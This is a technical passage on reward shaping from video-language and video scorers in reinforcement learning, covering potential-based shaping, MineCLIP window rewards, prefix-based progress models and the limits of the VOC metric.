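The reward at the last step therefore subtracts what the agent received at earlier steps. Suppose the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the score is 0.9 just before the final step. A successful final step gives a reward of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and a failed one gives −0.9. The penalty for a near miss is large because the agent has already received about 0.9 from earlier steps.

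Keeping the final potential instead can make an agent too cautious. For example, a robot might have to choose between hovering beside an object at a score of 0.9 until time runs out and attempting a grasp that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise drops the object, which scores 0. If we ignore discounting and the starting score, a success earns 1 from the task and 1 from the final score, so the attempt averages 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 for hovering. With a final potential of zero, the attempt averages 0.4 and hovering earns 0.

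When differences are the *only* reward, the designer must do the opposite and keep the final score. Setting it to zero would give every episode the same total, $-F_0$, and leave the agent with nothing to learn. The two rules fit together, because the last corrected difference splits into two parts:

$$\gamma F_T - F_{T-1} = \underbrace{\gamma F_T}_{\text{task reward}} + \underbrace{(\gamma \cdot 0 - F_{T-1})}_{\text{shaping with final potential } 0}$$

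A pure difference reward is the same as giving the final score at the end and shaping it with the earlier scores. The agent's goal is to maximize this final score, $F_T$. If $F_T$ scores the whole prefix, the goal is the same as with a whole-episode score (apart from the discount), but if it scores only a window, the goal concerns only the last few frames.

Parac and colleagues use both kinds of step-by-step reward in one system. At each step, their agent receives the change in an estimate of the task reward it has earned so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final estimate. They also add a potential-based term that estimates progress towards the next stage of the task. This term speeds up learning without changing the agent's final performance.

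### Scores that depend on history

Nothing in the telescoping sum requires a score to depend only on the current state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that take the history $h_t$ of all states visited so far:

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$$

A prefix score can therefore serve as a potential. Unlike a single-frame score, it can be higher at step 110 if the arm has already opened and shut the drawer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that passes the same point on its way to open a drawer and on its way back. The two frames look alike, but the first is four steps from the goal and the second is one step away, so a model that receives single frames would predict about 2.5 steps for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a sequence of earlier frames.

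The same argument covers the image-based potential of Krack and colleagues, who were concerned that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the sum telescopes along each trajectory, so shaping changes the expected return of all policies by the same amount, including memoryless policies that act on partial observations. Partial images can still make the shaped rewards harder for a critic to predict, but they don't change which policy has the highest expected return.

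A history-dependent potential keeps the goal the same but makes the reward at each step non-Markovian. This brings back the critic's difficulty with hidden history. Shaping lowers the value at each step by $\Phi(h_t)$, which a critic can't compute if it receives only the current state.

The potential may also change during training, for example because the designer keeps improving the video model. Bahrpeyma explains that each score must then have the same value both times it enters the sum, when the agent arrives at a step and when it leaves. Recomputing only the newer score of a stored transition breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current model gives a valid shaping reward for that model, but the critic's targets then change whenever the model does. Scores also shouldn't depend on later events. If a designer rescales all of an episode's scores after it ends, $F_0$ can depend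 on what the agent did, and the total no longer differs from the goal by a fixed constant.

Even a raw-score reward keeps the same goal if its total is subtracted before the episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops a general method for converting existing bonuses into potential-based form, and Bahrpeyma describes a later version that can spread the subtraction over many steps. If the subtraction comes only at the end, the agent that holds the drawer at 0.8 receives 0.8 on each of 100 steps and then loses all 80 at once. This preserves the goal, but the agent has to learn it from a single delayed correction.

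### The same goal can be easier or harder to learn

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how quickly an agent finds one. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping but starts with its action values set to the potential. Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess about how good each state is. Bahrpeyma notes that the exact equivalence holds for learners that store their values in a table and shouldn't be assumed for neural networks.

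The ideal first guess is the optimal value function, $\Phi = V^*$. The best action in every state then has an expected shaped reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

The shaping term has the same form as the critic's one-step error in GAE, with $\Phi$ in place of $V$. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic subtracts $\Phi$ from its predictions, shaping leaves these errors unchanged, as long as the implementation doesn't rescale rewards. Shaping therefore helps mainly while the critic is still poor. If opening the drawer raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent immediately receives $0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.394$. With an untrained critic and no shaping, that action would get only 0.0045 times the final score.

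A misleading potential can cancel this benefit. In the lava world, Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest path through the gap. They ran each one ten times, with an agent that saw a 7-by-7 area around itself. Average final success was 93% with the shortest path, 61% with the straight line and 76% without shaping. The straight-line agents learned no faster than the unshaped ones, and early in training 53% of their episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

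The rule for final states helps explain the deaths in lava. These potentials are negative distances, so setting the potential to zero at the end gives a positive reward for entering either the goal or the lava. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava earns about 0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. This advantage disappears over a full episode, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that.

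Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. In the world with a wall instead of lava, and with a smaller field of view, three of ten shaped runs never learned, while all ten unshaped runs did. The failed agents went in loops. Negative potentials give a small bonus for each step spent away from the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to turn this bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

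## What does scoring a sliding window gain, and what does it break?

With a 16-frame window, the 128-frame drawer episode yields 113 scores instead of one. An action can affect the reward almost at once, which makes credit assignment much easier. However, each score covers only an eighth of the episode.

### How MineCLIP scores 16 frames

Several research groups have reused a window reward developed for Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and hunt or farm animals. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used contrastive learning to train a video-language encoder, MineCLIP, on 640,000 short YouTube clips of people playing the game, each paired with the player's commentary at that moment.

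At each step of reinforcement learning, MineCLIP receives the agent's latest 16 frames. An image network turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers, and a small second network combines the 16 vectors into one. Consecutive windows share 15 frames, so the program stores their vectors and runs the image network only on the newest frame. RoboCLIP's encoder, S3D, can't reuse results for single frames because it processes all the frames of a clip together.

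Fan and colleagues built two versions of the second network. One averages the frame vectors, which discards their order. The other is a two-layer transformer, which uses attention to relate the frames to one another and can use their order.

MineCLIP then compares the clip with $N$ sentences, only one of which describes the task. For "shear a sheep", the others include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". If $s_i$ is the clip's scaled similarity to sentence $i$, and sentence 1 describes the task, the probability of the task is

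$$P_t = \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}$$

A random guess would give each sentence a probability of $1/N$. The DIRECT reward is whatever $P_t$ adds to that, and DELTA is the change since the previous step:

$$r_t^{\text{DIRECT}} = \max\!\left(P_t - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right), \qquad r_t^{\text{DELTA}} = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

*RL-GPT* (2024), for example, uses DIRECT with 31 other sentences, so $1/N$ is about 0.03. A probability of 0.60 then gives a reward of 0.57, while a probability of 0.02 gives zero.

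$P_t$ indicates which sentence fits the clip best, not whether the agent has finished the task. For example, footage of a cow standing in a field may fit "milk a cow" better than any sentence about sheep, long before the agent has any milk.

### Did agents learn from it?

Fan and colleagues trained agents with PPO and self-imitation, in which the agent also learns to copy its own best episodes. They tested eight tasks for which the game can check success. The table gives average success rates over three training runs. The "manual" reward is hand-written and uses the game's internal data, such as the distance to the animal.

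| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Manual reward | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 6.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 60.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
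| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Adding the attention version of MineCLIP to a sparse success signal raised the average success rate across the eight tasks from about 7% to 37%. Because the MineCLIP agents also received a bonus for succeeding, these results don't show what a window reward can do alone. The manual reward averaged 45%. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between it and the MineCLIP version, but a test on eight tasks would detect only a large difference, and the manual reward was far better on both sheep tasks.

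Attention clearly beat averaging on the animal tasks, which suggests that the arrangement of frames within a window carries useful information. But averaging did better against zombies.

On four other tasks, the game can't check success, and MineCLIP supplied the only reward. Agents dug holes and laid carpets in more than 90% of episodes, but found an ocean in only 33% and a portal in only 37%. The attention version of MineCLIP also determined which episodes counted as successes. Its labels closely matched human labels on 200 episodes per task, but agents trained to raise a score may produce footage that the model misclassifies in ways a fixed set of episodes doesn't reveal.

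### Chasing a cow and staring at a portal

The reward formula mattered about as much as the network. On the four animal tasks, Fan and colleagues compared DIRECT and DELTA with a reward equal to $P_t$.

| Task | DIRECT | $P_t$ alone | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

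Yet they used DELTA for the portal, ocean, hole and carpet tasks, because DIRECT could lead an agent to stare at an object without moving closer or interacting with it. They report that DELTA worked better for static objects, but they published a comparison only for the animal tasks.

The two findings are compatible. A portal stays where it is, so an agent can keep $P_t$ high by standing still and looking at it. Raw scores create this incentive to wait, and these tasks had no success bonus to outweigh it. To keep a cow in view, an agent has to follow it as it wanders, which brings the agent close enough to act. The animal tasks also had the success bonus. In a later study with the same formula, success added 100 points, while the window reward had a weight of 0.1 and could add less than 50 points over a 500-step episode, so an agent could never get more reward by waiting than by finishing.

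DELTA probably fails on animal tasks because it passes every fluctuation in the score into the reward. If the cow walks out of view, $P_t$ falls and the agent gets a negative reward, whatever it did. The changes over an episode also add up to less than 1, which is little guidance for a long chase. Fan and colleagues didn't test these explanations. It is also unclear why DIRECT did so much better than $P_t$ alone, but it gives no reward for footage that matches no better than chance, which removes a lot of meaningless variation.

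### The same reward in other hands

In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target is in view, so the rewards do little to help an agent that has to approach it. Their model, CLIP4MC, keeps MineCLIP's architecture and the DIRECT formula but changes the training.

They began by cleaning the data. They produced better transcripts, cut each clip to a single coherent scene and favoured clips in which the object named in the commentary looks large. Then they deliberately mislabelled some clips with small objects. If the object fills a share $A$ of the image, its clip trades places with another clip in the batch with probability

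$$p_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \times \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{A}{0.02}\right)$$

A clip loses its correct sentence a quarter of the time when the sheep fills 1% of the image, but never when it fills 2% or more. The encoder therefore learns to score distant targets lower. For cows, the correlation between reward and apparent size rose from 0.62 with the original MineCLIP to 0.81.

The change helped most on tasks where the target runs away. Success rose from 12% to 40% for hunting cows, from 29% to 46% for sheep, from 2% to 31% for pigs and from 0% to 26% for chickens. With the original MineCLIP, the chicken hunter tended to look at the sky. Milking and shearing hardly changed. An animal's apparent size is visible in a single frame, so the improvement came from measuring the present moment better, not from better capturing what happens over time. The change also can't help with a task like digging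 a hole, where the object doesn't exist until the agent has finished.

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports the same conclusion. MineCLIP's reward tracked the distance to the target less closely than a reward designed as a proxy for that distance, and agents trained with the proxy reward were better at milking and shearing.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, used MineCLIP as a baseline for a new method and got much worse results from it. The table gives success rates from three studies for agents trained with the original MineCLIP.

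| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 84.1% | 31% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 73.2% | 20% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 11.6% | 9% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 82.7% | 11% |

The success rate for hunting a cow ranges from 9% to 84% with the same encoder, so the rest of the training setup matters at least as much. Jiang and colleagues left out self-imitation but gave the policy a memory. The 2026 baseline had neither self-imitation nor a success bonus, and its reward was MineCLIP's raw score for the task instead of DIRECT. In that study, agents trained on the success signal alone did better than the baseline on all four tasks. A window reward can therefore be worse than a sparse one when it is the only reward and has no corrections.

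VLM-AR3L reached between 52% and 95% on these tasks. It combines a score for the current frame with a comparison between that frame and the one 16 steps earlier, which amounts to a window with only its two end frames. A small network, trained on the judgements of a large vision-language model, makes the comparison. It gives +1 if the later frame is clearly closer to the goal, −1 if it is clearly further away and 0 otherwise.

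In a toy task, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. A score based on single positions can't keep rising for a whole lap, because the agent ends each lap where it began. The comparison can reward every move in the right direction, and agents trained with it learned the task while agents trained with position scores failed. Such rewards don't telescope, so they can add up even when the agent returns to where it started. That suits this task, but it would be a fault if an agent could collect reward by opening and shutting a drawer forever.

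### Scoring a frame in every window that contains it

MineCLIP's window includes no frames after the current one. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces Video-TADPoLe, which also uses later frames. Its scorer is a text-to-video diffusion model, which learned to make videos by removing noise from them.

The program adds noise to a window of the agent's footage, and the model predicts that noise twice, once with the task description and once without. The reward is higher if the description changes the prediction a lot, a sign that the model finds something in the footage that relates to the text. A second term rewards footage for which the description makes the prediction more accurate. Each frame gets its own score $q$ within each window, and its reward is the average over all $n$ windows that contain it:

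$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(t)$$

where $q_i(t)$ is the score of the frame produced at step $t$ in the window where it comes $i$th. With $n = 4$, the frame from step 20 appears in windows that end at steps 20, 21, 22 and 23, so the program can't compute its reward until step 23. In exchange, the frame counts as the beginning, middle and end of a movement.

This reward suits walking, because a single frame can't show speed and no final pose marks success. A simulated humanoid trained with it scored 146 on the simulator's own measure of walking, compared with 26 for one trained with a similarity reward from ViCLIP, a contrastive encoder that received eight frames at a time. An agent trained on the measure itself scored 275. For a simulated dog, the three scores were 60, 15 and 280. The dog trained with ViCLIP's reward struck a pose and held it, so scoring several frames together doesn't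 guarantee that the reward favors motion.

Tasks with a recognizable end state gain less. With single frames, the same approach averaged 56% on nine Metaworld tasks, including opening and closing drawers, doors and windows. In *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Video-TADPoLe averaged 40% on the same tasks with eight-frame windows. The experiments used different diffusion models and numbers of runs, so the gap can't be attributed to the window alone, but there is no sign that the window helped.

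### What never fits into one window

A clip must span at least 61 frames to include both the drawer opening at step 40 and closing at step 100. A 16-frame window therefore shows at most one of these movements, and its score cannot depend on whether the other happened.

Summing the window scores doesn't recover the order of the actions. Suppose the instruction is "press the button, then wave", and the two actions are 60 steps apart with the arm at rest in between. An episode with the actions in the wrong order contains the same windows in a different order, so its total score is the same.

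Summing the window scores also rewards repetition. Suppose that a window scores 0.5 if it shows the drawer opening or shutting and 0.1 otherwise, and that each movement appears in 16 windows. An episode of 113 windows totals 11.3 if the drawer never moves. Opening and shutting the drawer once adds $2 \times 16 \times 0.4 = 12.8$, for a total of 24.1. An agent that does this three times gets 49.7, even though the task doesn't call for repetition.

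One remedy, used in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), is to give the agent a MineCLIP reward only when the score, smoothed over 50 steps, reaches a new maximum for the episode. The agent then can't keep collecting reward by repeating an action or staring. But in the drawer example, opening the drawer already sets the maximum at 0.5, so shutting it earns nothing. The reward now also depends on the highest score so far, which may date from any earlier point in the episode.

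Difference rewards telescope, so they avoid rewarding repetition, but their total is just the score of the last window minus that of the first. In the drawer task, the last window shows a shut drawer and an arm at rest whether the agent did the task or stayed idle, so both get the same total. If episodes have a fixed length, the agent can get a higher total by delaying the task so that the drawer is just closing when the recording stops.

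### Late rewards and hidden frames

An action changes the next frame, which then stays in 16 successive windows. If the score peaks only when the window contains the whole movement, the largest reward may come up to 15 steps after the action that began the movement, and the agent's actions in between share the credit.

This delay is tolerable. Fan and colleagues ran PPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so even with an untrained critic, an action 15 steps before a reward gets about 40% of that reward's weight. Opening the drawer gets only 0.45% when the only score comes at the end.

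Rewarding the change in score from one window to the next can also penalize the agent when earlier progress leaves the window. When the drawer's opening enters the window at step 40, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the agent receives a reward of 0.4. When the movement leaves the window at step 56, the score falls back to 0.1 and the agent loses 0.4, although it has done nothing wrong. A critic with access to the previous frames could predict this loss, but one that receives only the current frame can't and may attribute the loss to the action at step 56.

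Window rewards therefore remain non-Markovian, but they depend on only a short stretch of frames the agent no longer sees. With 16-frame windows, frames before the current one can affect only the next 14 rewards. Giving the policy and the critic the previous 15 frames would remove the problem for raw scores. MineCLIP's agents received one frame at a time, along with readings such as their position and last action. The program already stores the frame vectors, so supplying 15 more would have required little computation, though it would have added 7,680 numbers to the input. The 2026 baseline stacked four frames, and Jiang and colleagues used a recurrent network, which can learn to retain relevant information from earlier frames.

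The start of an episode needs its own rule because no full window exists for the first 15 steps. The 2026 baseline sets the reward to zero during those steps. Early actions can still receive credit later, since their frames remain in the first full window. But an episode that ends in success at step 10 gets no window reward.

### Footage the encoder doesn't know

MineCLIP was trained on videos of human players, who mostly move the camera smoothly. An agent early in training acts almost at random, and in Fan and colleagues' setup a single action could turn the view by as much as 60 degrees. They found that the resulting jerky footage made MineCLIP's rewards much less reliable when the agent most depended on them, so they penalized abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities over three steps. Jiang and colleagues trained good agents without this penalty.

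The sliding window also creates a less obvious mismatch in speed. The training clips last between 8 and 16 seconds, and MineCLIP receives 16 frames spread evenly over each, so neighbouring frames are half a second to a second apart. Minecraft normally updates 20 times a second. If the agent acts at every update, its latest 16 frames cover less than a second, and everything appears to move 10 to 20 times more slowly than in training. Taking only every tenth or twentieth frame would match the training speed, but the window would then span 150 to 300 steps, and Jiang and colleagues' milking and shearing episodes last only 200.

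### How long should a window be?

A window is long enough if it shows everything needed to judge whether the agent is doing the right thing. A few frames are enough for a gait, a sword strike or the approach to an animal, and a single frame is enough for a drawer that only has to end up shut. Tasks that depend on order, a count or the initial state need a window that reaches back to the relevant event, and the designer may not know in advance how far back that is.

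Lengthening the window brings back the problems that sliding windows were meant to solve. A 61-frame window could cover both movements of the drawer, but the first 60 steps would have no full window to score. With an untrained critic, an action 60 steps before a reward would also be credited with only 2.5% of it. Sampling every fourth frame covers the same stretch with 16 frames but may miss brief events. A 128-frame window would cover the whole episode and give it a single score.

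The limited direct evidence on window length favours short windows for walking. Luo and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames in 2024 and found that agents did consistently worse with 8 or more. These agents learned a coherent, repeated motion, but their pose matched the description less well. The 2025 experiments nevertheless used 8-frame windows, starting a new one every four steps to save computation. For VLM-AR3L, the distance between the two compared frames made little difference.

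Another approach keeps the window short and adds a summary of what came before. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a video-language model receives the latest frames, the first frame of the episode and its own previous progress estimate. It reasons in words about what has changed, then gives a new estimate between −100 and 100, which is clipped and scaled to produce the reward. If the estimate was 50 after the drawer opened, the model can raise it to 100 when the window shows the drawer closing, whereas the estimate can stay at 0 if the drawer was never touched.

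Agents trained only on the model's scores, without demonstrations, began with random actions and reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 manipulation tasks. With GPT-5 as the scorer, they reached that level on 7. Schroeder and colleagues still found that the model missed brief events and gave moderate scores to arms that were near their object but had done nothing more. Because the model receives its previous estimate at each step, a mistake can carry forward, so the researchers sometimes withheld that estimate during training to make the model rely on the video. The estimate may also reflect anything since the start of the episode, so giving a critic the latest frames no longer makes the reward Markovian. The critic would also need the first frame and the previous estimate.

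## What does scoring the episode so far gain, and what does it break?

Unlike a 16-frame window, a prefix still contains the drawer's opening when the drawer shuts. Suppose a scorer gives 0 to a recording in which the drawer hasn't moved, 0.5 once it has opened and 1 once it has also shut. The difference reward is then 0.5 at step 40, when the drawer opens, and 0.5 at step 100, when it shuts. The total doesn't fall when the opening is more than 16 frames old, and opening and shutting the drawer a second time doesn't raise it.

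### The last prefix is the whole episode

Because the last prefix is the complete recording, undiscounted difference rewards add up to the whole-episode score $F_T$ minus the first frame's score $F_0$. A designer can therefore replace a single reward after 128 steps with a smaller reward at each step and still reward the same behaviour.

The total reward is correct as long as the last score is correct. Suppose the arm hovers near the handle at step 60, and the scorer wrongly adds 0.2 to the score from then until step 80. The agent receives 0.2 too much at step 60 and 0.2 too little at step 80, and the errors cancel. This helps algorithms that use complete returns. The return from step $t$ is $F_T - F_{t-1}$, and the scorer produced $F_{t-1}$ before the agent chose its action at step $t$, so an error in $F_{t-1}$ adds noise but doesn't favour one action over another.

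With GAE, the cancellation is incomplete. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, and with a critic that doesn't predict the correction, the action at step 60 gains 0.2 from the error and loses only $0.2 \times 0.9405^{20} \approx 0.06$ when the scorer corrects it at step 80. That leaves a net credit of 0.14 for a movement that achieved nothing. The action at step 80 receives the full penalty of 0.2, although nothing went wrong at that step.

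A critic can predict the correction only if its input includes $F_t$, which can't be determined from the current state. A designer can add $F_t$, a single number, to that input. The expected final score may still depend on events that the state doesn't record.

### How models score an unfinished episode

In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a network to output a score after every frame. An image encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a transformer combines these vectors with the encoded instruction. They tried comparing separate video and text vectors by cosine similarity, as methods related to RoboCLIP do, but found that the video vector lost too much information about whether the task was complete.

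Their training combines a contrastive loss, which matches videos with their captions, and a ranking loss on successful videos:

$$\sum_t \max(0,\; F_t - F_{t+1})$$

The ranking loss is zero as long as the score never falls, and it grows with every drop. Failed episodes are used only as videos that match no caption.

On 25 simulated Metaworld tasks, agents trained with only a success signal succeeded 58% of the time, and agents that also received the critic's score succeeded 78% of the time. Success was measured at the point in training where the simulator's hand-written reward solves each task. Agents using a version of the critic trained on videos of real robots reached 63%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

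A ranking loss only requires later scores to be at least as high as earlier ones. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets an exact target instead. After $t$ frames of a successful video with $T$ frames, the score should be $t/T$. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the score should stay at 0.

Rewinding a successful demonstration creates a simulated failure. The edited video plays forward to a random frame, then backward through some of the preceding frames. For example, a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might run forward to frame 60 and back to frame 40. The robot then appears to grasp the cup and drop it, and the target rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.4.

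In simulation, ReWiND trained its reward model and policy on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. The reward model was also trained on public robot videos. The policy then practised eight new tasks for 100,000 steps each. Its typical success rate reached 79%, about twice that of agents trained with Video-Language Critic's score. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

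These agents received the raw score at every step, plus a bonus when a person or the simulator reported success. The telescoping argument therefore doesn't apply to them, and the bonus has to outweigh the incentive to wait at a high score.

*Robometer* extends the approach to more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. Nobody knows the right score for each frame of a failed attempt, but a successful attempt is clearly better than a failed one. The model is therefore trained with two losses, one for predicting progress within successful videos and one for judging which of two videos better carries out the instruction. It also learns from rewound videos and predicts success at each frame.

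On a real arm, training with Robometer's scores raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. But a separate model had divided that task in advance, and Robometer's success prediction triggered the move to the second stage, so the result doesn't show that one prefix score can track progress through both stages.

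Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use a general video-language model with no further training. The prompt contains the prefix and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of "True" as the model's answer:

$$F_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_0, \dots, o_t,\, g)$$

This avoids asking for a percentage, a kind of answer that open models often get wrong.

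Until the task is complete, the correct answer is always "False". A model that always gave the correct answer with full certainty would therefore produce a flat score followed by one jump, which is again a sparse reward. TOPReward is dense only because the model's confidence in "False" falls gradually.

Chen and colleagues checked that the score depends on the instruction. Over 150 successful episodes, it averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. They also built a success detector from a comparison of early and late prefixes and a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it ranked a random success above a random failure 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Robometer's success prediction.

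They haven't tested TOPReward as a reward for an agent that learns by trial and error. Instead, they used it to weight the steps of recorded demonstrations:

$$w_t = \min\big(e^{0.2\,(F_t - F_{t-1})},\; 2\big)$$

A robot that imitated the weighted demonstrations did better on all six tasks than one that imitated them unweighted. On two tasks, weighting raised the result from 7 to 10 out of 10. When the score of the episode so far drops at a step, this method only gives that step less weight. Reinforcement learning would penalize the step, so errors in the score could do more harm there.

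### A model can act as a clock

A prefix also reveals how much time has passed, and in successful demonstrations elapsed time predicts progress well. If demonstrations last between 90 and 110 steps, a model that ignores the images and outputs $t/100$ is always within about 0.1 of the target $t/T$. The ranking loss of Video-Language Critic would not penalize this model.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) measures how well this shortcut works in two tasks where a robot repeats a movement. Elapsed time alone correctly predicted the number of completed repetitions 89% of the time in one task and 80% in the other. The paper studies policies with memory, not reward models, but both learn from the same kind of data. According to the paper, demonstrations also contain almost no idle stretches, so nothing in training penalizes a model for relying on time.

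Suppose a score rises by 0.01 at every step, whatever the agent does. If the reward is the change in score, the agent learns nothing from it in episodes of fixed length. If the reward is the score itself, it can be harmful, because it grows as the episode goes on and an agent whose success ends the episode gets more reward by delaying success.

A transformer normally receives a code for each frame's position in the video. Zhang and colleagues found that ReWiND's network could "cheat" by inferring progress from these codes, so they gave a code only to the first frame. Restoring the codes on all frames raised the rank correlation between score and time in successful videos of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85. But it lowered the correlation for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts from 0.82 to 0.71. Both changes are what one would expect if the network had started to rely on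 frame position.

The countermeasure removes the most direct information about the order of the later frames. This loss is acceptable for closing a drawer, but not for a task in which order matters, such as "press the button, then wave".

### Shuffling the frames

The shortcut also appears in models that weren't trained to estimate progress. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate what percentage of a task was complete in each frame of a video. When the frames were in order, its estimates tended to rise steadily whether the robot succeeded or failed.

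Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames, then asks a model to estimate a completion percentage for each one in turn. The model can use all the images and its earlier answers. GVL tells it which frame came first in the original video, because many videos would be equally plausible in reverse. A program then puts the answers back in the original order.

After shuffling, a frame's position no longer indicates progress, so the model has to judge from the images. The recovered percentages usually rise in a successful video and tend to follow no clear order in a failed one. Ma and colleagues used this difference to classify simulated attempts as successes or failures, with 71% accuracy. Without shuffling, the results for successes and failures looked largely the same.

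But shuffling also removes order information that the model needs. In the drawer episode, the frames at steps 20 and 110 look alike, so a model that receives them shuffled has no way to determine which came before the opening and no basis for giving them different scores. And if one robot presses the button and then waves, and another waves first, their shuffled frames may be practically the same set of images, so GVL can't identify which robot followed the instruction.

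GVL also needs the full video before it can score any frame, so it can't supply a reward during the episode. A designer could shuffle and score each prefix separately, but the model would then have to produce a new list of percentages at every step.

### Why a high VOC can't expose a clock

To evaluate GVL, Ma and colleagues introduced *Value-Order Correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between predicted progress and the time order of the frames. It is 1 if the predictions rise throughout a video, around 0 if they are unrelated to time and −1 if they fall throughout. The only label it needs is that the video shows a competent success, so researchers can compute it for thousands of recordings.

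For the same reason, VOC can't detect a scorer that only tracks elapsed time. In a smooth success, progress and time put the frames in the same order, so that scorer gets a VOC of 1, just as a perfect one does. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass a frame-order test.

When a robot loses progress, VOC can be higher for a scorer that only tracks elapsed time than for a perfect scorer. For example, if the robot drops an object before the fourth of five frames, true progress might be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. A perfect scorer then has a VOC of 0.7, because its fourth value is lower than its second and third, while the elapsed-time scorer still has a VOC of 1.

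Results from *Robometer* show how far VOC can diverge from usefulness. The table compares VOC on successful videos with the average difference in final score between successes and failures. Robometer computes VOC with an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation. RoboFAC is a collection of robot failures and corrections, and Qwen3-VL is the general model Robometer is built on.

| Test videos | Scorer | VOC | Success minus failure |
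|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | Robometer, trained on progress only | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Unfamiliar scenes | Robometer, full training | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| RoboFAC | Qwen3-VL, trained on RoboFAC | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| RoboFAC | Robometer, not trained on RoboFAC | 0.65 | 0.14 |

Adding comparisons and failures to training quadrupled the gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts, while VOC barely changed. On RoboFAC, the scorer with the higher VOC gave successes and failures almost the same final score, so an agent could learn very little from it about which attempts worked.

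TOPReward's VOC results have the same limit. On 497 successful episodes with an eight-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.94, compared with 0.32 for GVL with the same model and 0.86 for Robometer. Chen and colleagues say that VOC doesn't measure whether a score depends on the instruction, so they also tested wrong instructions. That test rules out a score that depends only on elapsed time, but not one that starts higher for the right instruction and then rises with time. Their success-detection result is better evidence, because there the model has to distinguish between complete videos that end differently.

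VOC is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a scorer whose values don't rise during a clean success can hardly reward progress. Testing whether the scorer measures anything besides time requires videos in which time passes without progress.

### Scores that have to fall

An agent in training often undoes its own work. If it opens a drawer and then knocks it shut before completing the task, the prefix score has to fall, or the agent keeps its reward for the opening. Video-Language Critic's ranking loss never trains the model to lower the score, since it uses only successful videos and penalizes every decrease. Liu and colleagues warn in *TimeRewarder* that models trained only on successes may overrate the unfamiliar failures an exploring agent produces.

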